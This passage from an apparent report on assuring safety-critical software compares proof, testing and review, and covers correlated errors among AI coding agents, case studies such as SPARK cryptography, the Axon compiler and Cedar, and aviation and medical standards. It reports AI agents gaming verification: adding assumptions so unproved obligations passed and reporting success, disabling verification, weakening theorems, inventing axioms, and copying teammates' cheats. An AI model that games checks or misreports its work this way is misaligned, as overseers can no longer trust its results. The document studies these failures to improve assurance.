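0.00001  +  0.001 × 0.01  =  0.00002
```

The system then fails on at most about 2 in 100,000 demands. If the engineers made A ten times as reliable and B a hundred times less likely to be imperfect, the product would shrink a thousandfold, but the total would only halve because the allowance for common causes would stay the same. Guidance for British civil nuclear systems recommends never claiming less than 1 in 100,000 for that allowance.

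An incident in February 2005 shows how a common cause can defeat a well-protected system. An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed fuel transfer, and the one judged healthier was in charge, but it had a fault that prevented it from sending commands. A separate device measured the low fuel level, but the designers had made the warning computer ignore that device unless both fuel computers had failed. The same mistaken way of judging a computer's health had therefore disabled both the backup and the alarm. The crew declared an emergency and landed in Amsterdam.

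### Proving and testing one program

The multiplication rule doesn't apply directly to a program that engineers have both proved and tested. Two channels run at the same time, so B can act when A fails. But the proof and the tests are finished before the pump reaches a patient, so neither can stop the motor if the program then computes a wrong dose.

Even with a valid proof, software may be imperfect because its specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby's argument depends on a channel that never fails critically, and a proof is only evidence that a channel meets this condition.

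For a single program, they use a weaker formula:

```
P(program fails)  =  P(program is imperfect)
                     × P(it fails on a demand, if it is imperfect)
```

A proof is a reason to believe that the program is unlikely to be imperfect, and a long run of tests without a failure is a reason to believe that it would rarely fail even if it were. This is the reasoning behind combining 99 percent confidence in a proof with millions of hours of clean tests. It is weaker than the argument for two channels because engineers can't directly measure how often an imperfect version of the program would fail. They can test channel A and observe how often it fails, but they have no version of the program that they know to be imperfect to test in the same way. Both probabilities also depend on people having understood the requirements. If they haven't, the proof may be about the wrong specification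 and the test oracle may accept the wrong outputs.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, model this problem mathematically. An imaginary expert has to decide whether a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The argument has two parts: a proof, which depends on the specification, and tests, which depend on the oracle. Doubt about the specification makes the expert doubt the oracle too. In one fairly plausible example, adding the second part still reduced the expert's doubt to a third.

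Littlewood and Wright also found that favorable evidence from the second part can reduce confidence. For example, a test record much cleaner than anyone expected could lead the expert to suspect the oracle, and then the specification, which came from the same requirements. They take no position on whether real experts would react this way.

The practical lesson for designers is to build a second channel where they can, because a small, proved monitor that can stop the motor supports a stronger argument than the same effort spent on more checks of the main program. Littlewood and Rushby recommend that monitors check safety properties of the whole system, since critical software usually follows its detailed requirements and the mistakes are often in the requirements themselves.

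### The same mistakes from different AI models

AI makes it easy to produce many versions of a program or many reviews of one, so it again matters whether they fail independently. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with agents in place of students. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of 69 attempts passed the 200 entry tests. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

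Most of the failing programs made the same geometry mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), that circle has a radius of 13, but a circle with a radius of 5 can contain them. Using different programming languages didn't help much. There were 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs had failures, and 81 of those pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

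Ron and colleagues nevertheless consider voting useful, because it reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which caused more than half of all the failures. The share with no failures rose less, from 56 percent of single programs to 68 percent of groups. Voting protects against unusual mistakes but does little about common ones, and the worst group still failed on 419 inputs because at least two of its three programs were wrong each time.

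Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found the same pattern on 224 contest problems with twelve models. A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 percent, which is 44 percent of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24 percent of the expected improvement. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when it asked for an unconventional solution. Failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, where high-stakes software most needs an independent check.

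The models in these two experiments are no longer the best, and it isn't clear whether better models will make more or less similar errors. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on multiple-choice questions, more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong. It also found more similar errors among models that shared a developer or architecture.

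Studies outside programming also report strong overlap in models' errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

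At least one model was right, however, on 98.4 percent of those legal questions. A majority vote discards the correct answer when most models are wrong, but a safeguard can still use it, because one justified objection is enough to stop a release. Teams that use several AI reviewers should therefore investigate each serious objection instead of counting votes. More reviewers also raise more false alarms, so someone has to determine which objections are justified.

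A developer's models share some errors, so an AI reviewer may accept a wrong program from its own model family because it would have written the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* raises this concern about AI judges in general, but none of these studies compared reviewers from the same family with reviewers from other families on the same code. The indirect evidence is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex approved about a quarter of its own faulty specifications, whereas agents that had copied vulnerabilities from surrounding code often recognized them when asked to review their work. A model can evidently catch some of its own mistakes, so a same-family review is worth running, but it shouldn't count as an independent one.

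### Cheating that spreads between agents

Models that learned from similar data can make the same mistakes without communicating. Agents that work together can also pick up bad behavior from one another. In the Harvard preprint that prompted Mawer's trial, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

Copying of this kind would weaken the safeguards even if it were much less common. Suppose a coding agent and a reviewing agent each cheat on 2 percent of tasks when they work apart. If they cheat independently, both cheat on 0.04 percent of tasks. If the reviewer's rate rises to 40 percent whenever the coder cheats, both cheat on 0.8 percent of tasks, 20 times as often.

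The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how false proofs spread among research agents through a shared library. According to tbreak, about 24 percent of the agents objected, for example by checking the proofs and warning others, but they had no way to stop the spread.

In a related case, agents exchanged exploits on a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that these agents may have had little influence on one another, because they probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

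### Removing shared causes

Shared context between agents is the easiest common cause of failure to remove. A reviewing agent needs the requirements and the code, but not the coding agent's notes, its explanation of why the program is right, or a message board where both can write. Keeping these from the reviewer prevents one agent's misreading or cheating from reaching the other, though some work is repeated. The reviewer can still read the explanation after recording its own findings.

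Using a different model helps only partly. In an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, mixing models captured 44 percent of the possible gain, compared with 24 percent without mixing. Changing the method probably helps more. An agent that writes both the code and its tests can put the same misreading into both, and a second model may share it, but a solver that searches for counterexamples has no training data in common with either model.

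Shared *tools* are harder to notice. Suppose the pump's proof and its tests both use the same table to convert between micrograms and milligrams. Neither would catch a wrong entry in that table. Proof checkers had this problem when lean4lean copied code from Lean's official kernel that contained a bug. Engineers can list every library, translator and compiler that two safeguards share, then check each one separately or replace it in one of the safeguards. They can also avoid many shared tools at once by running some tests on the finished pump, with a measuring cylinder under the needle.

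Nearly everything depends on the same *requirements text*, and changing the models or tools cannot correct errors in it. Knight and Leveson describe a project in which Ramamoorthy and colleagues produced two independent formal specifications and compared them mathematically before anyone wrote the program. In another project, one person wrote the specifications in three different languages, so they were independent only in form. For the pump, an engineer and a hospital pharmacist could write the dosing rules independently, and a solver could then search for a patient for whom the two versions differ. If both people forget the daily maximum, the solver will not detect the omission. Accident reports from earlier pumps might still reveal it, because they record what happened to patients regardless of what was in the requirements.

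## Projects that combined proof, testing and review

A few projects have used several safeguards on the same code and recorded what each one caught. These records are the most direct evidence for the second and third premises, that every safeguard misses important faults and that different safeguards miss different faults. People had written most of the code in the 2026 proofs about open-source libraries and Signal, while AI agents wrote both the program and its proofs in some other projects from that year.

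### Security software in Ada and SPARK

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) gives the fullest account. Philipp, who works for the German security company secunet, had agents build security software in Ada, mostly in SPARK, the language's verifiable version. The software includes encryption and hashing functions, newer cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers, and programs for secure connections, such as SSH, which people use to control remote computers. The agents, running on GPT-5.5 and later on Claude Opus 4.8, wrote about 76,000 lines. Philipp gave high-level directions and reviewed the results, but wrote none of the code or proofs.

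The agents had to get each module past a series of checks, which Philipp ranks from strongest to weakest:

1. GNATprove, SPARK's verifier, tries to prove every obligation.
2. Known-answer tests compare the program's outputs with correct ones published for the standard.
3. The program exchanges messages with an independent program that follows the same standard.
4. Timing tools look for operations whose duration depends on secret data, because an attacker could measure it.

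Not every module went through all four. The agents also wrote their own tests and ran them before attempting a proof, and Philipp read the specifications. All 49,280 obligations eventually had proofs. About a tenth of them concern a data structure that a person had written. Two obligations were too hard for the automatic solvers, so an agent proved them in the proof assistant Isabelle.

GNATprove proved that the code for the hash functions, the AES cipher and a key-exchange function called X25519 computes the results defined by a mathematical description. For all the quantum-resistant cryptography and all the connection protocols, it proved mainly that the program never overflows a number, reads outside an array or uses a variable before it has a value, so that code could still give wrong answers.

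FrodoKEM is a quantum-resistant method for two parties to agree on a secret key, and it comes in several sizes. An AI agent implementing it wrote a routine that always packs two bits of the message into each number, which is correct only for the smallest size. Every proof succeeded, as did the known-answer tests for the smallest size. Only the tests for the larger sizes exposed the fault.

The other was the SSH program. After two computers have agreed on a secret, each derives its encryption keys by hashing four items in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them:

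```
standard:  key = HASH(K, H, X, session_id)
agent:     key = HASH(K, X, H, session_id)
```

*K* is the shared secret, *H* is a hash of the opening exchange, and *X* is a letter that distinguishes the keys. The swap breaks no array bound, so every proof succeeded. The opening exchange with OpenSSH, an independent program, also appeared to work, because it depends only on *H*, but the first encrypted packet failed. If the agent had tested its program only against a copy of itself, both sides would have made the same swap and the connection would have worked.

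The cases Philipp uses to show the limits of proof mostly show what can go wrong when too little is proved. Neither module had a formal statement of the right output. A specification with the four items in the right order would have ruled out the swap, but the agent would have written that specification too and could have repeated its misreading there. Philipp therefore suggests that standards bodies publish formal specifications with their documents. Philipp describes no wrong output from the functions with a full proof of correctness, which is mildly encouraging for proof where a complete specification exists.

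Human review caught a different kind of problem. In the first attempt at ML-KEM, another quantum-resistant method, the agent couldn't prove some obligations, so it added statements that made GNATprove assume them and reported success. Philipp noticed and added a rule against this to the agent's instructions. The agent then began to switch off verification for whole sections of code. That setting can't be banned entirely because code that handles network connections needs it, so a person still has to judge each use.

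Some risks remained after all the checks. The proofs assume that the compiler is correct and that the unverified code for random numbers and networking works correctly. Philipp didn't separately audit the tests that the agents wrote. The study doesn't count the faults that GNATprove stopped during development, so it can't show how much each safeguard contributed.

### A compiler that an agent wrote and proved

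*Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) names the faults that proof and each of the other safeguards caught. Axon translates a simple programming language into instructions for ARM processors. Claude Code wrote all of it in 34 days under Rinard's supervision, including the language definition, the processor model and the Lean proofs.

Tests came first because an agent can write and run them in almost no time, while proofs took up most of the project. For each change the compiler's optimizer makes to speed up a program, it must produce a certificate containing an argument that the program still behaves the same way. A small checker, which unlike the optimizer has been proved correct, rejects the change if the argument fails, and the compiler continues without it.

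Rinard gives these examples of what each safeguard caught:

| Safeguard | Faults it caught |
|---|---|
| Tests | The remainder operation overwrote a number it still needed; array bounds checks branched on a meaningless value; the compiler used a register that macOS reserves |
| Certificate checker | An optimization assumed that a variable set to a constant in a loop always keeps that value, which is false if the loop sets it to two different constants |
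| Proof | One way of copying a decimal number produced no instruction; some variables had no storage; two names could refer to the same register |

According to Rinard, the proofs would have exposed the first two faults in the top row anyway, but with more effort. They could easily have missed the third. The proof's model covers the processor, which allows any program to use register x18, but not the operating system, which forbids it. Testing revealed the fault when a compiled program gave a different result from a reference version. Similarly, kirancodes found an overflow in lean-zip by fuzzing a layer that the proof assumed was correct.

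The proof found faults in unusual cases, such as copying a number from memory to a register when both the source and the destination had to be of a particular kind. Rinard did not design the tests to find such faults, so the project doesn't show that better tests would have missed them.

Human review was light. Rinard didn't read the verified code, and only skimmed the roughly 1,900 lines of language definition, processor model and unverified code, concluding that they looked "broadly plausibly correct". Rinard reports at least one remaining mismatch between the processor model and real processors. Some instructions multiply two numbers and add a third, rounding once at the end. The processor model rounds after each step, so the last digits of a real result can differ from those the theorem guarantees.

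As in Philipp's project, the agent sometimes tried to avoid difficult proofs. It weakened a theorem's conclusion, added assumptions or left out part of the proof, and argued that this was acceptable. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports a more serious case, in which people had written the code and AI wrote the proofs. An early version of the system reported that it had finished 97.1 percent of a cryptographic library that Signal uses. An audit then found that 11 of the proofs relied on axioms the system had invented, and that 5 others had broken neighboring modules. At that point, the rules against cheating were only in the prompt, and no mechanical check enforced them.

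### Agent-written software without proofs

Two other projects from 2026 had agents write the code but used no formal proof. One of them went wrong in an instructive way.

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a platform that a healthcare practice uses for notes, scheduling and payroll. The operator who built it with Claude had no training in software engineering, so she couldn't review the code. Each change went through automated tests and then review by a second agent that hadn't seen the first agent's conversation. The operator then tried the change in a private copy of the system, and it went live only if she approved it.

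This worked well for pages and features that she could see. The clearest failures were in background tasks, where she had to rely on what other software reported:

- Several monitors checked that steps of a backup had taken place, but not that anyone could restore the data from it.
- An audit stopped running and raised no alarm.
- A report calculated its pass rate from the checks that had returned a result, so checks that never ran disappeared from the total.
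- A monitor mistook a long but legitimate task for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

In the third failure, if 90 of 100 checks pass and the other 10 never run, the report shows a 100 percent pass rate. All four failures arose in safeguards. Adding more safeguards doesn't help if nobody confirms that they run and measure the right thing, and a safeguard that can change the system can itself cause harm. The operator, who said she doesn't trust a test just because it passes, deliberately recreated old failures to see whether the tests caught them.

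The platform is not a medical device, and the study gives no evidence that a patient was harmed. On an infusion pump, a monitor with a similar error could stop a drug that a patient needs.

*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) includes a comparison with human work, which most of this evidence lacks. Agents running mainly on Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote ten standard Linux programs in C, including the search tool grep, using the manuals as their specification. The agents turned each manual into a checklist and a set of tests, designed the program, worked on the code until the tests passed, and then audited the result. A person settled the questions the manuals left open.

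The researchers then fuzzed the new programs and the latest human-written versions in the same way. The agents' programs were usually at least as reliable. They had fewer memory errors but were more likely to hang, for example in an endless loop. Fuzzing found faults that the agents' own tests had missed. The models may have seen the original programs in training, although the researchers noticed no clear similarities in the code. Fuzzing rarely reveals wrong answers, so the comparison measures only part of reliability.

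### Cedar, a human-written precedent

Amazon's engineers were combining proof and testing before AI agents could do either well. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes Cedar, a language for writing policies about who may do what in an application. A policy might say, for example, that only a task list's owner may delete it. Cedar's authorizer uses these policies to allow or deny each request, so a fault in it could give a stranger access to private data.

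The Cedar team wrote two versions of its authorization policy language. Applications use the Rust version, which has about 15,700 lines. A much simpler version of its main parts, written in about 1,700 lines of Lean, serves as the specification. The team proved theorems about the Lean version, such as that one matching "forbid" policy overrides any number of "permit" policies. It uses differential testing to check the Rust version against the Lean one. Every day, a fuzzer spends six hours on each test, generating policies and requests and comparing the two versions' answers. For parts with no Lean version, such as the policy parser, the team used property-based tests.

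Proof found 4 bugs, all in the validator, which checks policies for mistakes before anyone uses them. Testing found 21, with 10 from differential testing and 11 from property-based testing. Disselkoen and colleagues say that this process catches subtle bugs that evade code review and ordinary unit tests.

One of the four bugs made the validator run forever on certain inputs. Lean accepts this kind of function only with a proof that it always finishes, and the team found the bug when they tried to write that proof. The random tests had missed it because they were extremely unlikely to generate a triggering input.

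The differential tests also found mistakes in the specification. The Lean version wrongly rejected "::", a valid way of writing part of an internet address. The two versions also gave different lengths for the same text, because length can mean the number of bytes, characters or visible symbols. Neither answer was clearly wrong, but the team decided the feature would confuse users and removed it. A proof about the Lean version alone would not have revealed this ambiguity.

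Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that their random tests missed. One is the endless loop that proof caught. For three others, the tests never called the faulty part of the program, and three more involved malformed input that the generators didn't produce. The remaining two were in code that the tests covered, but the generator never produced an input that triggered them. Even a generator that reached every line often produced trivial policies. In a typical run, 35.5 percent of the conditions it generated were simply "true" or "false". A new generator reduced that to 9.7 percent.

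### ShardStore, a human-written precedent with little proof

Amazon's storage service S3 keeps customers' files on a very large number of disks. In *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node*, Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues (2021) describe ShardStore, the program that manages the data on each disk. Engineers were constantly changing its roughly 44,000 lines of Rust. The team judged full proof impractical for a system of that size and complexity, and accepted weaker guarantees.

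In place of a formal specification, they wrote *reference models*, small programs that do the same job in the simplest possible way. The model for a complicated index on disk, for example, is an ordinary lookup table in memory. All the models together have 450 lines. The checks cover three situations:

- In normal operation, property-based tests apply the same random series of commands to ShardStore and the model, and compare the results.
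- For crashes, the model also states which recent changes a crash may erase, and the tests interrupt ShardStore at random points.
- For tasks that run at the same time, a tool tries different orders of their steps.

These checks stopped 16 faults before they reached customers: five in normal operation, five involving crashes and six involving simultaneous tasks. Two of the 16 were in the reference models. The team did not check crashes during simultaneous tasks because it had no good automated way to do so.

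One of the faults could lose data if two tasks overlapped. A background task wrote part of the index to disk and then recorded its location. A second task freed space by discarding anything without a recorded location. If the second task ran between those two steps, it discarded the new part of the index. The tool that varies the order of steps found this fault before any reviewer saw the code. The engineers fixed it by locking the new data until its location was recorded.

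In another case, every test used a very large cache, a store of recently used data, so the program rarely ran its code for fetching data that wasn't in the cache. A later change introduced a fault in that code, which the tests missed but someone noticed in manual review. When the team made the cache smaller, the tests found the fault too. The team then began to measure which parts of the code their tests reach.

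The ShardStore team used proof for one small part of the system, the code that reads data back from disk. They proved that this code can't crash on any data up to a certain size, however corrupted, and fuzzed it with larger inputs. Building the first models and checks took two specialists nine months and a third specialist three months. ShardStore's own engineers, who had no background in formal methods, have since taken over most of the work. Bornholt and colleagues knew of no fault that had reached production despite the checks, but did not rule one out.

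### Faults that testing or AI review missed

Two recent projects give clearer examples of what proof adds to code from experienced teams. *A blueprint for formal verification of Apple corecrypto* (2026) describes Apple's proofs about the cryptographic library in its operating systems, which run on more than 2.5 billion devices. Apple's early code for ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant method for digital signatures, lacked a step, so in rare cases a number could leave its expected range and make the result wrong. Apple says its existing tests would not have detected this. It still used tests to check some message lengths that its proof tool couldn't handle and to look for leaks of secret information.

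Category Labs compared proof with AI review on the same faults. Its blockchain, Monad, accepts payments before processing them, so each account keeps a reserve to cover its fees. The first design protected only the sender's reserve, so if Alice had authorized a program to act for her account, a payment that Bob started could empty her account. The company found this flaw in 2025, before anyone had written the code, while trying to prove that every accepted payment can cover its fee.

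In a trial a year later, Claude Opus 4.8 read the original design and missed that fault. It did find a second fault, which a human reviewer and the proof had also revealed.

However, the proof covered only the design. When engineers wrote the program, they introduced the timing fault that crashed one computer on the test network. Category Labs later proved that the corrected function matches the design, and says that doing this earlier would have exposed the fault.

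### Which safeguard caught which fault

| Type of fault | Example | What caught it | What missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very rare input | Cedar's validator could run forever | Proof | Random tests |
| Missing step in a calculation | Apple's early ML-DSA code | Proof | Existing tests, by Apple's account |
| Gap in a design | Monad protected only the sender's reserve | Proof | AI review in a later trial |
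| Departure from a published standard | Swapped items in the SSH keys | Trial against OpenSSH | Proof that covered only run-time errors |
| Mistake in some configurations | FrodoKEM's larger sizes | Known-answer tests for those sizes | The same kind of proof, and tests of the smallest size |
| Rule outside the proof's model | Axon used a reserved register | Comparison with a reference program | A proof could easily miss it, according to Rinard |
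| Mistake in the specification | Cedar's Lean version rejected a valid address | Differential testing | Not reported |
| Unlucky timing | ShardStore lost part of its index | A tool that varies the order of steps | Human review had not begun |
| Code that tests rarely reach | ShardStore's cache | Human review | Property-based tests |
| Skipped proof | Assumed obligations in ML-KEM | Human review | GNATprove |

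These projects are good evidence for the second premise. Proof, testing and review each missed at least one serious fault that something else caught, and a few clear examples are enough to support that premise.

The third premise needs more than examples, because it concerns how often the safeguards miss the same fault. Counts of the faults each safeguard found, such as Cedar's 4 and 21, don't measure this. If proof and testing would both catch the same 20 faults, whichever the team uses first is credited with all 20, and the other seems to add nothing. In Cedar, random tests found three faults in the validator before the team had finished proving the property those tests checked, and the proof might also have found them. The last column of the table is better evidence, but it leaves out any fault that nothing has caught.

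The projects are also few and unusual. Most of the teams had rare expertise in verification, and most of the software could be compared with a published standard or another program. A new kind of infusion pump would have neither. None of these cases is an aircraft or a medical device. The builders reported most of the results themselves, and a company whose safeguards failed badly has less reason to publish. No team built the same system once with one safeguard and again with all three, so nobody knows how many of these faults a single safeguard would have caught if it had been given all the time and money.

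Researchers could measure the overlap directly by extending the railway-signalling experiment to include proof. They would apply proof, testing and review separately to the same faulty programs and fix nothing until all three had finished.

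## What safety standards require of AI-written code

Regulators have to decide now whether an airplane or a pump may go into service, without waiting for an experiment that measures how much proof, testing and review overlap. Nobody can confirm a failure rate of one in a billion hours by testing alone, so regulators mostly judge how engineers developed and checked the software. The main standards are older than coding agents, and their requirements don't depend on who or what wrote the code.

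### Levels, traceability and coverage in DO-178C

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the US organization RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE developed together. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes the standard as an acceptable way, though not the only way, to show that software meets the regulations.

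A safety assessment assigns the software a level based on the worst failure condition it could contribute to. The level determines how many *objectives* the engineers must meet. One objective is that the code complies with its detailed requirements.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check | Code that tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition within every decision |
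| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No minimum |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No minimum |

These objectives are only indirectly linked to a failure rate. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the work of meeting them justifies confidence that the software has few or no faults, and that the safety record of commercial aircraft supports this.

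*Traceability* means recording which requirement each piece of code and each test serves. Suppose the infusion pump had to meet Level A. A high-level requirement might be that the software never exceeds the maximum dose. A low-level requirement, detailed enough to program from, might be to multiply weight by dose in 64 bits and then compare the result with the maximum. Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?* explains that engineers trace these links in both directions, confirming that every requirement has code and tests and that every line of code has a requirement. Tracing from code back to requirements would expose a feature that an agent added without being asked.

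*Structural coverage* measures how much of the code the tests exercise. Suppose the pump's motor may run only under these conditions:

```
if dose_remaining and (in_range or nurse_confirmed):
    run motor
```

Level C requires tests to reach every statement, which test 1 below does alone. Level B also requires every decision to come out both true and false, which takes tests 1 and 2. Level A requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, and that takes all four:

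| Test | Dose remaining | In range | Nurse confirmed | Motor runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

If the programmer had accidentally written "not nurse_confirmed", tests 1 and 2 would still pass, but test 3 would start the motor when it shouldn't.

Under DO-178C, testers write tests from the requirements and then check which code the tests didn't run. Code that no test reaches points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code with no purpose. A coding agent can easily write tests from the code instead, generating inputs until it has covered every condition and recording whatever the program returns as the correct output. Such tests would have full coverage but couldn't reveal a fault already in the program.

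An independent check is done by someone other than the developer, or by a tool in that person's place. If an AI agent wrote the code, the engineer who instructed it should count as a developer, not as an independent reviewer. It is less clear whether a second agent could count as independent. Models make many of the same mistakes, so regulators have good reason not to accept two agents running the same model as independent of each other.

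### What a proof may replace under DO-333

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, lets engineers use proof in place of some other checks. They must write the specification in a language with a precise mathematical meaning, justify that the method never accepts a false claim, and justify every assumption. The last requirement should catch errors like the one that hid a fault in SP1.

| Check | May a proof replace it? | Main condition |
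|---|---|---|
| Reviews of requirements, design and code | Yes, for properties that engineers can state formally | The method suits the property |
| Tests of low-level requirements | Yes | The proof is about the compiled program, or engineers show that compiling preserves the property |
| Structural coverage | Yes, where proofs have replaced the tests | Engineers show that the proofs and requirements leave no gaps |
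| Tests on the real hardware | No | None |

To replace structural coverage, engineers must show that the proofs cover each requirement fully, that the requirements are complete, that data flows only where it should, and that all code has a purpose. The completeness of the requirements is the hardest to show, as the forgotten daily maximum illustrates.

A proof about the pump's dose function could therefore replace its unit tests, but engineers would still have to run the software on the pump's processor. Airbus replaced unit tests with proofs for part of the A380's software before DO-333 existed. Some faults in lean-zip and the Axon compiler appeared only when the programs ran, which supports the rule that software must be run on real hardware.

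### Tool qualification under DO-330

*Tool qualification* means showing that a tool is reliable enough to depend on. Teams must qualify a tool if they want to rely on its output without fully checking it by hand, according to *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025). DO-178C sets a tool qualification level (TQL) from 1, the strictest, to 5, and a companion standard, DO-330, describes the work required for each level.

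| What the tool could do wrong | Example | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a fault into the software | A code generator | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss a fault, when the team also skips a different check because of its result | A code analyzer that replaces a review and also lets the team skip overflow tests | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss a fault | A tool that measures coverage | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

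TQL-1 is about as demanding as Level A, whereas a checking tool never needs more than TQL-4. Qualifying a checker is still a lot of work. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey about a verification tool of that name, lists what qualification involves: a document defining what the tool should do and the limits of its coverage, a plan for verifying it, a process for reporting and resolving anomalies, and controls to ensure developers use the qualified version. Each release that changes what the tool can do may need to be qualified again.

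### A coding agent as programmer or as tool

A team that treats a coding agent like a human programmer doesn't need to qualify the agent, but it must check all of the agent's work against every objective for the software's assurance level. Engineers sometimes treat conventional code generators the same way. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) describes how engineers combined generated and handwritten code, traced it to the design, and analyzed it both with and without running it.

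When a company modifies approved software, the FAA expects it to work out what the change affects and what engineers need to verify again. An agent that rewrites a whole file to fix one line makes that job much larger, so teams have a reason to limit what agents may edit.

The alternative is to qualify the agent as a tool and skip some checks on its output. Engineers have done this for conventional generators such as SCADE's KCG, which translates diagrams into C by fixed rules. They can define the correct translation of each kind of diagram and test the generator against that definition. A coding agent takes ordinary language as input, so no one can define the correct program for every possible request. TQL-1 would also require engineers to trace the tool's own code to requirements, which they cannot do for the billions of numbers inside a model.

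A language model may also give different answers to the same prompt, as leocamello points out in *DO-178C Traceability*. A team could reduce this variation by fixing the model, its settings and its random seed. But the agent might then repeat the same mistake every time, and a slight rewording of the request could still produce a different program. Good results on past requests are therefore weak evidence that the next program will be correct.

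A further obstacle is that providers replace their models every few months, while an aircraft's software may need maintenance for decades. A company could keep using one version of an open-weight model, but that version would become increasingly outdated.

Qualifying the tools that check the agent's work therefore makes more sense than qualifying the agent itself, because the standard's requirements for a checker are much less strict. Fast-changing proof tools would still be awkward to use this way. A company that relied on Lean for certification, for example, might have had to requalify it after each of the two kernel fixes in July 2026.

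### Other industries

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For systems that operate continuously, SIL 4 corresponds to a rate of between one dangerous failure per 100 million hours and one per billion hours. DO-178C sets objectives, while IEC 61508 has tables of techniques that show how strongly it recommends each one at each level. It recommends formal methods most strongly at SIL 4.

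**ISO 26262**, the standard for road vehicles, bases its safety levels on how badly a failure could hurt someone, how often the dangerous situation arises, and whether the driver could keep control. A tool needs no qualification if the rest of the process is very likely to catch its errors. This exemption would suit a coding agent whose output goes through strong checks. MISRA (2025) explains that when code is generated from a design model, engineers must run the same tests on both and compare the results. When an agent works from an English request, there is no such model to compare the code with, unless the team first writes a simple reference version, as Cedar's developers did.

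**IEC 62304**, the main standard for medical device software, sorts software into three classes by whether its failure could cause no injury, minor injury, or serious injury or death. It requires a documented development process and relies on a separate standard for risk management. Unlike DO-178C, it sets no minimum structural coverage, so the maker of an infusion pump has more freedom in choosing tests but must do more to justify them.

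### What regulators and standards bodies have said

Most new aviation rules about AI cover models that run inside an aircraft or help operate it, rather than ordinary code written by AI. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the framework covers machine learning and will later extend to generative AI. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026) lists ED-324, an aviation standard for products that contain AI, as planned for publication at the end of 2026.

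The clearest statement that applies to coding agents comes from a paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September. EASA writes that AI tools may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their output, but that a company relying on the output in safety work without such checks should qualify the tool to match the risk. The paper is not binding and discusses AI tools in general without mentioning code, but it does support using unqualified agents if their work is thoroughly checked.

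The FAA does not appear to have issued guidance specifically on AI-written aircraft software. Its *Generative AI Tools and Services* policy applies to the agency's own staff and contractors. Daleo (2026), in *Bedford*, reports that the FAA is considering AI for its work on certification projects. Without a special rule, a company that follows DO-178C has to meet the same objectives whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

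MISRA, a consortium that publishes rules for writing safe C and C++, has long relaxed some of them for *autocode*, which a generator translates from a design model much as a compiler translates a program. Rozenau (2025), in *How MISRA C 2025 Is Tackling AI & Rust Challenges*, reports that MISRA holds code from language models to the same standard as human-written code because their output lacks the predictability of autocode. Rozenau's employer sells tools for checking these rules.

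One reason for relaxing MISRA's rules for autocode is that nobody reads it. An industry expert quoted in Flaherty's *MISRA-C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C* gives the example of rules against names that people could misread because a letter looks like a digit. People may soon stop reading much of what agents write, too, but that wouldn't make agents as predictable as a generator, so MISRA would still have good reason to apply the full rules to their code.

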